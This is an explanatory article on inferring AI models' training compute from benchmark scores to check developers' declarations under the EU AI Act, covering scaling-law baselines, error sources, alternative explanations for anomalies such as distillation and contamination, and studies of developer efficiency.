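# Capability-to-compute anomalies as evidence of hidden compute or distillation

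## Training compute, capability scores and what counts as an anomaly

A capability-to-compute anomaly is a mismatch between how well an artificial intelligence model performs on tests and how much computation its developer reports having used to train it. Models trained with more computation generally perform better, and the relation is regular enough that researchers can estimate a model's training computation from its test results. Sometimes the estimate is far above the developer's figure. The developer may have left some of the training out of its report, trained the model on the outputs of a stronger one (a practice called distillation), or found a training method that needs less computation. Which explanation is correct matters to regulators because the European Union's strictest duties for AI developers begin at a fixed amount of computation.

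### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training a computer feeds it tokens in enormous quantities and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next one. All of this is arithmetic. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the whole process takes, and its unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. (Chip makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed. Training compute is a total.)

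For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × parameters × tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains where the six comes from. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter roughly once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds another four.

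The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens of text. Its training compute is about 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some operations, chiefly those that relate distant parts of a long text to one another, but this usually makes little difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues compared the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only the parameters in use. A developer can also calculate training compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, their running time,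 their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached.

### Why developers declare compute

Few developers voluntarily publish their training compute. The EU's AI Act requires many of them to record it and some to report it, because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different kinds of task) is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The small model above used less than a hundredth of that amount, and Llama 3.1 405B used about four times as much as the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of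 the law as of 27 July 2026, still includes the presumption, though the Commission can change the threshold. Developers of models above the threshold must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties cost money, so a developer whose model is near the threshold has a reason to report less compute than it used.

The declarations come from two legal duties. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that a model will meet it. The notification must give the compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how the developer estimated it. The Commission accepts any method that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. Article 53 also covers smaller models. It requires developers of general-purpose models, with an exemption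 for some open-source releases, to keep technical documentation that includes training compute, training time and energy use, and to give it to the authorities on request. The Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video.

A developer can lawfully and accurately declare a model's training compute while leaving out a great deal of the computation behind its abilities, because the legal definition of declared compute excludes it. The European Commission wants developers to count every operation that directly updates the model's parameters. They must also count the compute used to generate synthetic data (training text that a model writes), including any samples they discard, unless that data is publicly accessible. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts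 all 100. But developers need not count the compute used to train the parent model in a distillation, to train reward models (which grade another model's answers during training), or to run research experiments that only inform the staff.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, with a transition until August 2027 for models already on the market, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff a few days before those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

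The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set dealt with safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and the other with copyright and summaries of training data. Mondaq does not list declared compute among the subjects.

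### The proposal to check declarations by performance

A regulator who receives a compute figure has to decide whether to believe it. Erben and colleagues note that a developer could evade the rules by underreporting a model's compute or by not reporting a training run at all. Most of the remedies they discuss depend on cooperation. For example, cloud companies could disclose what their customers run, but about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and the legal basis for requesting this information is unclear.

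One remedy, proposed by Erben and colleagues, is to estimate a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. This requires access only to the finished model. The estimate relies on scaling laws, regularities measured across many training runs that relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text. That error in turn relates to benchmark scores. The regulator would compare the estimate with the developer's reported figure if the model was declared, and otherwise with the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest spot checks on models that developers place clearly below the threshold, and further investigation of models "performing unusually well for their reported compute".

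This idea is attractive for a unit of 36 people because it takes few resources and does not depend on trade secrets, but it is only a sketch. The study says the method could work "in theory" and does not estimate how often it would cast suspicion on honest developers or miss dishonest ones. Other findings in the study are reasons for caution. Compute predicts results pooled over many tasks, but the study describes even that correlation as weak, and it does not consider compute a reliable predictor of results on a single task.

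The proposal also infers only the compute of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, whereas the legal threshold applies to cumulative compute, which includes the later stages of refinement. The gap was small when legislators drafted the Act, since pre-training made up 90 to 99% of the total, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes in an essay written with policy staff at Google DeepMind. The later stages have grown since, and some of them improve test results far more per operation than pre-training does. A method that attributes all performance to pre-training will therefore overestimate the compute of a model that owes much of its score to those stages.

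The Commission does not need the inference to regulate a strong model, because it can designate one as a systemic risk on the basis of its capabilities, whatever the compute. The inference might add evidence about the developer's honesty, which is harder to establish than whether a model is capable.

### Residual, compute factor and flag

A capability score is a single number that summarises a model's results on one or more benchmarks. A baseline is a relation between score and training compute, fitted to a group of reference models. A model's residual is its actual score minus the score the baseline predicts from its declared compute.

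Heron is an invented model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text. Its developer applies the formula and declares 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under a third of the EU threshold. The baseline predicts a score of 50 out of 100 at that level and rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Heron scores 60, so its residual is 10 points.

Points on a test mean little to somebody checking a compute declaration, so the next step converts them. If the baseline rises by b points for each tenfold increase in compute, then

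compute factor = 10^(residual ÷ b)

Heron's compute factor is 10^(10 ÷ 10) = 10. It performs as if its developer had trained it with ten times the declared compute, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is three times the EU threshold. A flag marks a model as anomalous because its compute factor exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 5, Heron gets a flag.

The conversion depends heavily on the slope of the baseline. If the baseline rose by 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same residual would imply a factor of about 3.2, which is too small to flag. The Commission's 30% tolerance has little effect. Compute 30% above the declared figure would add only about one point on Heron's baseline, so ordinary imprecision in the declaration cannot account for a residual of 10.

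### Six explanations, one number

Hidden compute, meaning training compute that the developer used but did not declare, would explain Heron's score. At least five other things would explain it equally well. Every row of the table has a declared compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP and a score of 60.

| Explanation | What happened to Heron | Is the declared figure correct? | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
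| Hidden compute | The developer spent 3 × 10^25 FLOP and declared a tenth of it | No | 10 |
| A teacher's compute | Heron learned from the outputs of a much stronger model, whose training the developer need not count | Yes | 10 |
| Better methods | The developer's training method needs a tenth of the compute that the reference models needed | Yes | 10 |
| Better data | Careful selection of the training text saved the same amount | Yes | 10 |
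| Contamination | A fifth of the test questions were in the training text; Heron would have got half of those right anyway, so the leak added 10 points | Yes | 10 |
| Faulty baseline | The reference models' compute figures are ten times too high, so the baseline expects too little of an honest model | Yes | 10 |

Only the first row involves a false declaration. The second is the most awkward for a regulator, because the model depends on a large amount of computation that the rules allow to go uncounted. Epoch AI points out that compute-based policies typically count the student's training run but not the teacher's, even though the teacher largely determines what the student can learn.

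Developers routinely find better methods that reach a given capability with less compute, so a baseline fitted to last year's models will show this year's as anomalous even when nobody has hidden anything. The contaminated Heron, by contrast, is no more capable than the baseline predicts and would score 50 on fresh questions. A baseline can also mislead when all its compute figures are right. If its makers tested the reference models without tools and someone else tested Heron with web search or code execution, the residual partly measures the effect of the tools.

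Some cases fit more than one row. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 45% to 68% after extra training on high-quality synthetic data. The extra training used about 2% as much compute as the original training. This gain could go under better data, or equally under a teacher's compute, since another model had generated the data.

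Several explanations can also apply at once, and their factors multiply. Suppose that Heron's developer hid half of its compute (a factor of 2), used a method 2.5 times as efficient as the reference models' methods, and gained another factor of 2 from better data. The product is again 10. Someone who attributed the whole factor to hidden compute would correctly conclude that the developer hid some, but would overestimate the total compute by a factor of five.

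This comparison can also miss hidden compute. If the developer had used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, declared only a tenth of it, and trained Heron with a method a tenth as efficient as those of the reference models, Heron would have scored 50. Its residual would be zero and its compute factor 1.

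## Estimating training compute from benchmark scores

Heron's baseline was a straight line that rose by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. But real benchmark scores level off near 100% and rarely fall far below what guessing would give, so an estimate needs a curve. Researchers build the curve in the two steps that Erben and colleagues' proposal relies on. They first relate compute to error in predicting text, then relate that error to test scores. To estimate compute from a score, a regulator has to work through both steps in reverse.

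### From compute to test scores

The usual measure of how well a model predicts text is its loss, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Within one family of models (several sizes trained by the same method), loss falls as training compute C grows, and it follows a power law:

loss = h + c ÷ C^γ

Researchers find the constants h, c and γ by fitting the curve to a series of training runs. The constant h is the loss that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the rest of the loss by the same proportion, which would be about 11% if γ were 0.05.

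Estimating compute this way assumes the developer divides it sensibly between parameters and tokens. A developer who trains a very large model on too little text gets a higher loss for the same compute, so an estimate based on that model's performance will be too low.

Loss on the training text also predicts loss on other material. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* found simple power-law relations between the two, and its predictions still worked at 20 times the compute used to fit them. But a benchmark counts correct answers, and that count doesn't rise in proportion to the probability a model assigns to the right options. If training raises that probability from 1% to 10% on a question, the model still gets it wrong, but further training that raises it to 60% makes the model's answer correct.

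Scores therefore tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. They stay near chance at first, then climb steeply, and flatten out once models answer most questions correctly. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) found this pattern across models from different developers, though compute predicted their scores only moderately well. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) starts from the same curve.

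An S-curve becomes a straight line if one replaces the score with its log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 60% has 0.41, 90% has 2.20 and 95% has 2.94. With y for the score, the baseline is

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where b is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute and a sets the height of the line. On multiple-choice tests the score first needs a correction for guessing. With four options, guessing alone gives 25%, so a raw score of 62.5% is halfway between guessing and perfection and counts as 50%.

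### Running the curve backwards

Solving the equation for compute gives the estimate:

log₁₀(C) = (ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) − a) ÷ b

Comparing two scores on the same baseline cancels the height a, so the compute factor between them is 10^(difference in log-odds ÷ b).

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides realistic slopes. Across 809 models, log-odds on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose by 0.789 for each tenfold increase in compute. Separate fits for the major developers' smaller and larger models gave slopes of 1.096 and 0.467, respectively. The table shows how much more compute the same score improvements imply on each slope.

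| Rise in score | Difference in log-odds | Compute factor, all models (0.789) | Smaller models (1.096) | Larger models (0.467) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 0.41 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| 90% to 95% | 0.75 | 9 | 5 | 40 |
| 98% to 99% | 0.70 | 8 | 4 | 32 |

The first row is Heron's case. On the invented straight baseline, its 10-point residual implied a compute factor of 10, which is above the limit of 5, so Heron was flagged. For the same model and the same developer declaration, the factor is 3.3 on the slope for all models, which removes the flag, and 7.4 on the slope for larger models, which restores it.

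The lower rows show that near the top of the curve, small differences in score produce large differences in estimated compute. Going from 98% to 99% means one more correct answer on a 100-question test, but it multiplies the compute estimate by eight.

A straight line approximates the middle of the curve fairly well, and some published slopes are given in percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Epoch AI found that scores rose about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, for models above 10^24 FLOP. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics, the rise was about 17 points, though the results were much noisier. Ten extra points would therefore correspond to 6.8 times the compute on GPQA Diamond and 3.9 times on MATH Level 5. Epoch AI left out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because it had no compute estimates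 for them. Newer models also tended to score higher than older ones with the same compute.

### How errors carry through

An error in the score becomes an error in the exponent of the estimate, so it multiplies or divides the result. There are three main sources of error: the test has a limited number of questions, models with equal compute differ from one another, and the slope of the baseline is itself an estimate. If the three are independent, the standard error of log₁₀(C) is roughly

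(1 ÷ b) × √(t² + m² + d² × s²)

Here t is the error from the limited number of questions and m is the typical distance of reference models from the baseline, both in log-odds. The standard error of the slope is s, and d is the number of tenfold steps between the estimate and the middle of the reference data. The formula leaves out uncertainty about the line's height, which is small when there are many reference models.

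The first term is the easiest to calculate. For a test of n questions and a score of y, t is about 1 ÷ √(n × y × (1 − y)). On a test of 400 questions, a model that scores 50% has a t of 0.10. Dividing by the slope of 0.789 gives 0.13 orders of magnitude, so one standard error multiplies or divides the compute estimate by 1.3. At a score of 95%, the factor is about 2. A regulator can reduce this error by using a test with more questions.

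Real tests give similar figures. Epoch AI measured Llama 3.1 405B at 51% on GPQA Diamond, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 12 points, a 3-point difference in score changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.8 in either direction.

Adding more questions to the benchmark does not reduce the second term. If honest developers get very different results from equal compute, even a perfectly measured score gives an imprecise estimate of compute, and in practice m is usually much larger than t. Every term is also divided by b, so errors are larger where the baseline is shallower. Of the three baselines in the table, the shallowest is the one for larger models, which are the models that matter for the EU threshold.

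### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the influence of any one test. Ruan and colleagues did this with 77 models from 21 families, using standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted averages of scores on which models differ most. Models that did well on one benchmark mostly did well on the others, so a single weighted average accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three accounted for about 97%.

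Within each family, the main average rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and the fit was close (R² above 0.9, where 1 would be perfect), but each family had its own line. Ruan and colleagues call these relations observational scaling laws because they come from existing models rather than new training runs. To compare models across families, they calculate how much compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match each one.

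This method applies the same inversion formula to a combined score. The name "Llama 2 equivalent" is accurate because the result depends on Llama 2's training efficiency as well as the tested model's score. It equals the tested model's own training compute only if that model's developer was exactly as efficient as Meta was with Llama 2.

One of their experiments shows how much that condition matters. They fitted curves to the 47 models with the least compute and tried to predict how well 30 larger models would unscramble words and answer questions in Persian. The combined scores gave accurate predictions, while training compute gave much worse ones. They think this is probably because compute is not comparable across model families. So the link between test results and compute, which a regulator needs, is weak across developers, even though one set of test results predicts another quite well.

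The method also requires nearly every model to have taken the same tests, and this fails over longer periods because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and new ones appear. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid the problem by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks along with the capability of the models:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

In this formula, C stands for a model's capability (no longer for compute), D for a benchmark's difficulty, and α for how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-curve σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings.

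Suppose an easy test has difficulty 0 and α = 1, and a hard one has difficulty 1.5 and α = 2. Model A takes both and scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Both results fit a capability of 1. Model B takes only the hard test and scores 73%, which fits a capability of 2. The formula puts B one unit ahead of A on a scale that includes the easy test, which B never took.

Nobody knows the difficulties beforehand, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the capabilities and slopes. They used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and chose the values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. They kept only models with results on at least four benchmarks, to ensure enough overlap. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of α = 1.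 GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the public, regularly updated version of this scale. Epoch AI now builds it from 41 benchmarks and sets the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI has also added Bayesian modelling, which carries the uncertainty in the data through to the results.

To get from capability to compute, Ho and colleagues assume a straight line once more:

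capability = k × ln(compute) + constant

This equation was written to measure progress in training methods, which raises the constant, using models whose compute was known. Someone checking a developer's declaration knows the model's capability, but not its compute or the constant for that developer. With two unknowns in one equation, they can solve for compute only by assuming that the developer's methods were typical.

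The slope k is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues got 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2, 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and 0.22 when they pooled all models with known compute. A model 0.3 units above the baseline has a compute factor of 12 on the Llama 3.1 slope, 4.5 on the Llama 2 slope and 3.9 on the pooled one. The pooled slope is probably too steep, as they point out. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the pooled slope includes some of the gain from better methods.

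### What one number loses

A single capability number describes a model well if the model is about equally good at everything. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' formula predicted scores with an average R² of 0.81, but some of its errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and better on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google train for different things.

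Specialisation can make a model's training compute look smaller than it is, as well as larger. Epoch AI warns that specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own field. If a developer used an enormous amount of compute to train a model that only does mathematics, its residual on the index might be zero or negative, while its residual on MATH Level 5 alone would be huge. Neither residual would be a reliable guide to the total compute.

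*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* accounts for specialisation by scoring each model on four abilities instead of one. That describes the models better, but a compute check would then have to fit four baselines instead of one from the same number of reference models.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the capabilities extracted by combining benchmark scores are often little more than a proxy for model size. That is a serious flaw in a measure of ability, but a proxy for size could help in estimating compute. It would still be incomplete, because compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters.

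### Two regressions, two answers

Compute can also be estimated by regressing it on scores directly, rather than by regressing scores on compute and inverting the curve. The two methods give different estimates whenever models scatter around the fitted line.

Inverting the first fit gives the compute at which a typical model would reach this score, while the direct fit gives the compute that models with this score typically had. A model with an unusually high score for the reference group probably had a lot of compute, but probably also had good methods or some luck. The direct fit accounts for this by giving a compute estimate closer to the group's average than the inverted fit does.

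The gap depends on r², the share of the variation in scores that compute accounts for. If the inverted curve estimates a model's compute at ten times the average, the direct fit estimates it at 10^(r²) times the average. The two estimates are equal when r² = 1, but the direct estimate is only 3.2 times the average when r² = 0.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute about 32% of the variation in their data to compute. If that share is used as r², the direct estimate is 2.1 times the average.

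The inverted curve is better for checking a declaration. The direct fit depends on which models are in the reference group. Adding a few dozen large ones raises the typical compute at a given score, even though no model's efficiency has changed. The direct fit also pulls every estimate towards the average, which would favour a developer with something to hide. But the inverted curve is biased too, because it attributes a high score entirely to compute. The models that Erben and colleagues would single out for investigation will therefore include a disproportionate number from efficient or lucky developers.

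### Floors, ceilings and extrapolation

A benchmark can be used to estimate training compute only where scores rise steeply with compute. Models that can only guess get the same score even if one had ten times as much compute as another. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows how common this is among small models. The researchers trained ten language model variants at a series of compute budgets and scored them on 11 benchmarks. The average score on WinoGrande was still 50.8% at 10^20 FLOP, when guessing gives 50%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell as compute increased. The researchers dropped both benchmarks, along with a third that was too noisy because it had only 100 questions.

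WinoGrande is just as useless for the strongest models, because they answer nearly every question correctly. Ho and colleagues expect that it could not distinguish o1 from its successor o3, although the two are clearly separated on their scale.

Mistakes in the answer key make compute estimates even less reliable near the top of the curve. Suppose that 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, so that a perfect model scores 95%. At the slope of 0.789, a rise from 90% to 94% implies five times the compute if the ceiling is assumed to be 100%, but more than 120 times with the correct ceiling of 95%. The formula gives no estimate for scores above 95%, which a model could reach by luck or by having seen the faulty key.

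Test designers have to trade precision against range. *A Benchmark is a Sensor* explains that a test with questions of similar difficulty is sensitive to small differences in capability, but only within a narrow range. Spreading the same number of questions over many difficulties widens the range but makes the result noisier at each level. Combining benchmarks helps if, for at least some of them, the model under investigation is in the range where scores rise steeply with capability.

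The available reference models also limit how accurate an estimate can be. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, which fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to data from 485 models, found that predictions are generally most accurate when they come from models of similar size. Suitable reference models are hard to find for recent and powerful models because compute figures for closed models are scarce, as a comment on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes.

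When the neighbours are distant, the last term in the error formula dominates. The slope of 0.789 has a standard error of 0.192. If the reference data centred on 10^23 FLOP, a model near the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be two orders of magnitude away, and the slope's standard error alone would make its compute estimate uncertain by a factor of about 3 in either direction. At 95% confidence the factor would be about 9, giving a range of about 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP before accounting for differences between developers.

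Even that range assumes that the slope stays the same beyond the data, and the slopes for smaller and larger models suggest that it does not. If a baseline fitted to small models is applied to a large one, a rise from 50% to 60% implies 2.3 times the compute, whereas a baseline fitted to large models implies 7.4 times.

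## How much models with the same training compute differ

Models trained with equal compute get different scores, and m in the error formula is the size of that scatter. Mertens and colleagues measured it across their 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separated the scatter due to developers from that due to individual models.

### A regression that includes the developer

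Most of their scores come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models that ran until March 2025. They corrected each model's MMLU-Pro score for guessing, converted it to log-odds and fitted

log-odds = constant + b × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect represents progress that all developers share. The developer effect is a company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title, which could come from better data, fine-tuning, teacher models or engineering. Ten well-known developers each have their own effect, and the rest fall into three groups by model size. The remainder is specific to each model.

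These developer effects are in log-odds and convert to compute factors in the same way as a single model's residual. Multiplying compute by M adds b × log₁₀(M) to the log-odds, where b is the slope, so a developer with an effect of e scores the same as a developer with an effect of zero and M = 10^(e ÷ b) times the compute. Microsoft's effect is 1.407 and the slope is 0.789, so M is 10^1.78, or about 60.

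Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to estimate how much each factor contributes to the variation in scores. This method averages a factor's share over every possible order of entering the factors into the regression. The order matters because compute and developer effects overlap. Across all models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation, and 47% is specific to individual models. Among models from the ten major developers, the figures are about 45% and 36%. Developer effects and shared progress account for the rest in both cases.

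These shares held up under several changes to the method, including a differently shaped S-curve and shorter time periods. Mertens and colleagues also found no statistically significant change in the slope over time.

### Differences between developers

The published effects give the following compute factors relative to small developers. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors and exclude uncertainty in the slope.

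| Developer | Effect (log-odds) | Compute factor | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 61 | 41 to 92 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 60.5 | 37 to 99 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 23 | 9 to 57 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 7 | 2 to 22 |
| Google | 0.627 | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 5 | 1 to 23 |
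| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

Microsoft's figure is high in large part because of its small Phi models, which it trained on text chosen with unusual care. The figures for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are almost useless on their own, because the data fit both the possibility that these companies are less efficient than a small developer and the possibility that they are hundreds of times more efficient.

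The ranking also depends on model size. Mertens and colleagues refitted the regression to the 61 models from major developers that had above-median compute. Microsoft's lead over DeepSeek shrinks from 27-fold in the full sample to 1.3-fold among these larger models. Nvidia drops from first place to last, about two log-odds behind Meta, the next lowest. With the larger models' slope of 0.467, that gap converts to a compute factor of more than 20,000. This is not a believable estimate of Meta's efficiency advantage over Nvidia, because with so few models per developer, one weak release can move a developer's effect a long way, and dividing by a shallow slope turns that error into an implausibly large compute difference.

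The measured difference also depends on which models the sample includes. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their fit of capability to compute, because the final training run does not include the compute used for a teacher model or a large amount of synthetic data. Mertens and colleagues treat teacher models as one possible part of the "secret sauce", so a developer that distils heavily will look efficient in their table.

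Giving each developer its own baseline in the regression would reduce the scatter, but it would also hide any developer that consistently underreports its compute. If a company declared a tenth of the true compute for every model it released, the regression would credit it with ten times its real efficiency, and each model would then look normal for that company.

### Differences between models from one developer

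Mertens and colleagues found that models still varied widely in compute efficiency after removing the period and developer effects. Among the ten major developers, models at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, the gap is 186-fold. They suggest that some developers may have trained specifically for mathematics.

If the scatter follows a bell curve, a 41-fold gap between those percentiles means one standard deviation is a factor of about 4.3 in compute. This is roughly 0.5 in log-odds, a usable value for m. The limited number of questions contributed only 0.10 on a 400-question test, so nearly all of the error in a compute estimate comes from real differences between models. With the slope for all models, Heron's compute factor was 3.3, which is less than one standard deviation from normal.

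The cause of a model's remainder is unknown by definition. Mertens and colleagues list experimentation, specialisation, fine-tuning choices and improvements a company made partway through the period as possible causes. Hidden compute in a single model would also be part of the remainder.

### Compute at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), an institutional summary of the work, repeats the figure. This share seems hard to reconcile with a 41-fold scatter. If compute explains nearly all of the best models' performance, a large residual in one of them should be a strong sign that something is wrong.

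But the percentage comes from a different calculation, which measures how much each part of the regression contributed to the scores of the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute's share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, an estimated 10^27.6 FLOP compared with 10^23.9. With a slope of 0.789, this increase adds 2.9 log-odds, more than the whole difference between the models' scores of 30.2% and 84.6%. Shared progress added 0.7 and the developer effects 0.3, while the two models' remainders subtracted 1.3.

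The difference in score is attributed to compute because the two models used such different amounts of it. A regulator, however, compares models that declare the same compute, such as 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and declared compute explains none of the differences in score among them.

The same two models show how large residuals can be at the frontier without any concealment. According to the published coefficients, Llama 2 70B scored as well as a typical Meta model of its period with 13 times the compute. Meta published the model's size and number of training tokens. GPT-4.5 scored as if it had a quarter of its estimated compute. A limit of 5 would flag Llama 2 70B but could miss a large amount of hidden compute in GPT-4.5.

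### What the sample leaves out

Many of the 809 models share a base model. Mertens and colleagues found token counts for 211 base models, which account for 770 models on the leaderboard. Most of the others are fine-tuned versions, and where a developer gave no token count for the fine-tuning, Mertens and colleagues used the base model's. Models with identical recorded compute can therefore differ because different people fine-tuned them. Using the base model's count probably has little effect on the compute figures, because fine-tuning usually adds few tokens, and results barely changed for the models where both counts were available. But the full sample contains many amateur variants that no regulator would inspect, so the 41-fold figure, which covers only the major developers, is more relevant.

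Mertens and colleagues had data on few large proprietary models, and they relied on outside estimates of size and training data for 16 models. When they removed those 16, DeepSeek V3 became the best model of the last period. Compute was still the largest contributor to its improvement over Llama 2 70B, although the published contributions do not add up to the difference between the two models' scores. Their compute figure for DeepSeek V3 appears to count all of its parameters instead of only those used for each token, which would make the model look less efficient than it was.

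The most serious gap in the MIT sample is that it has no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because their data did not include the compute that such models use at run time. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1 far outperformed GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, without much more training compute. Epoch AI also reports that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

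Adding the ten models back made progress at the frontier less dependent on scale but left the division of variation unchanged. The unchanged division offers little reassurance, because ten models out of more than 800 could not have shifted it much. Nobody seems to have published a figure for reasoning models equivalent to the 41-fold one.

A reasoning model has no single score to compare with its training compute, because its score also depends on how much compute it uses to answer. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compares 19 reasoning models by the compute they use to answer, rather than by training compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that larger run-time budgets raised scores on seven demanding benchmarks, by a lot on very hard mathematics and much less on software engineering. Differences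 in score between reasoning models with the same training compute would therefore partly reflect how testers ran them.

### The best that a given amount of compute can buy

An inspector is interested in unusually good models more than in the average one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the upper edge of performance at each level of compute. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations, mostly from two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and tested another 2,400 downloadable models themselves. The models date from 2022 to March 2026. The compute figure for each model includes only the base model's pre-training and excludes anything done to the model afterwards.

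They define the capability boundary as the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed. It follows an S-curve:

boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + β × log₁₀(C))

Here y₀ is the floor of the curve and L its height, so the ceiling can be lower than 100%. Zhang and colleagues weighted the error for a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as for one the same distance below it (0.98 against 0.02), whereas an ordinary regression weights the two equally. The best-fitting curve therefore has about 2% of the models above it.

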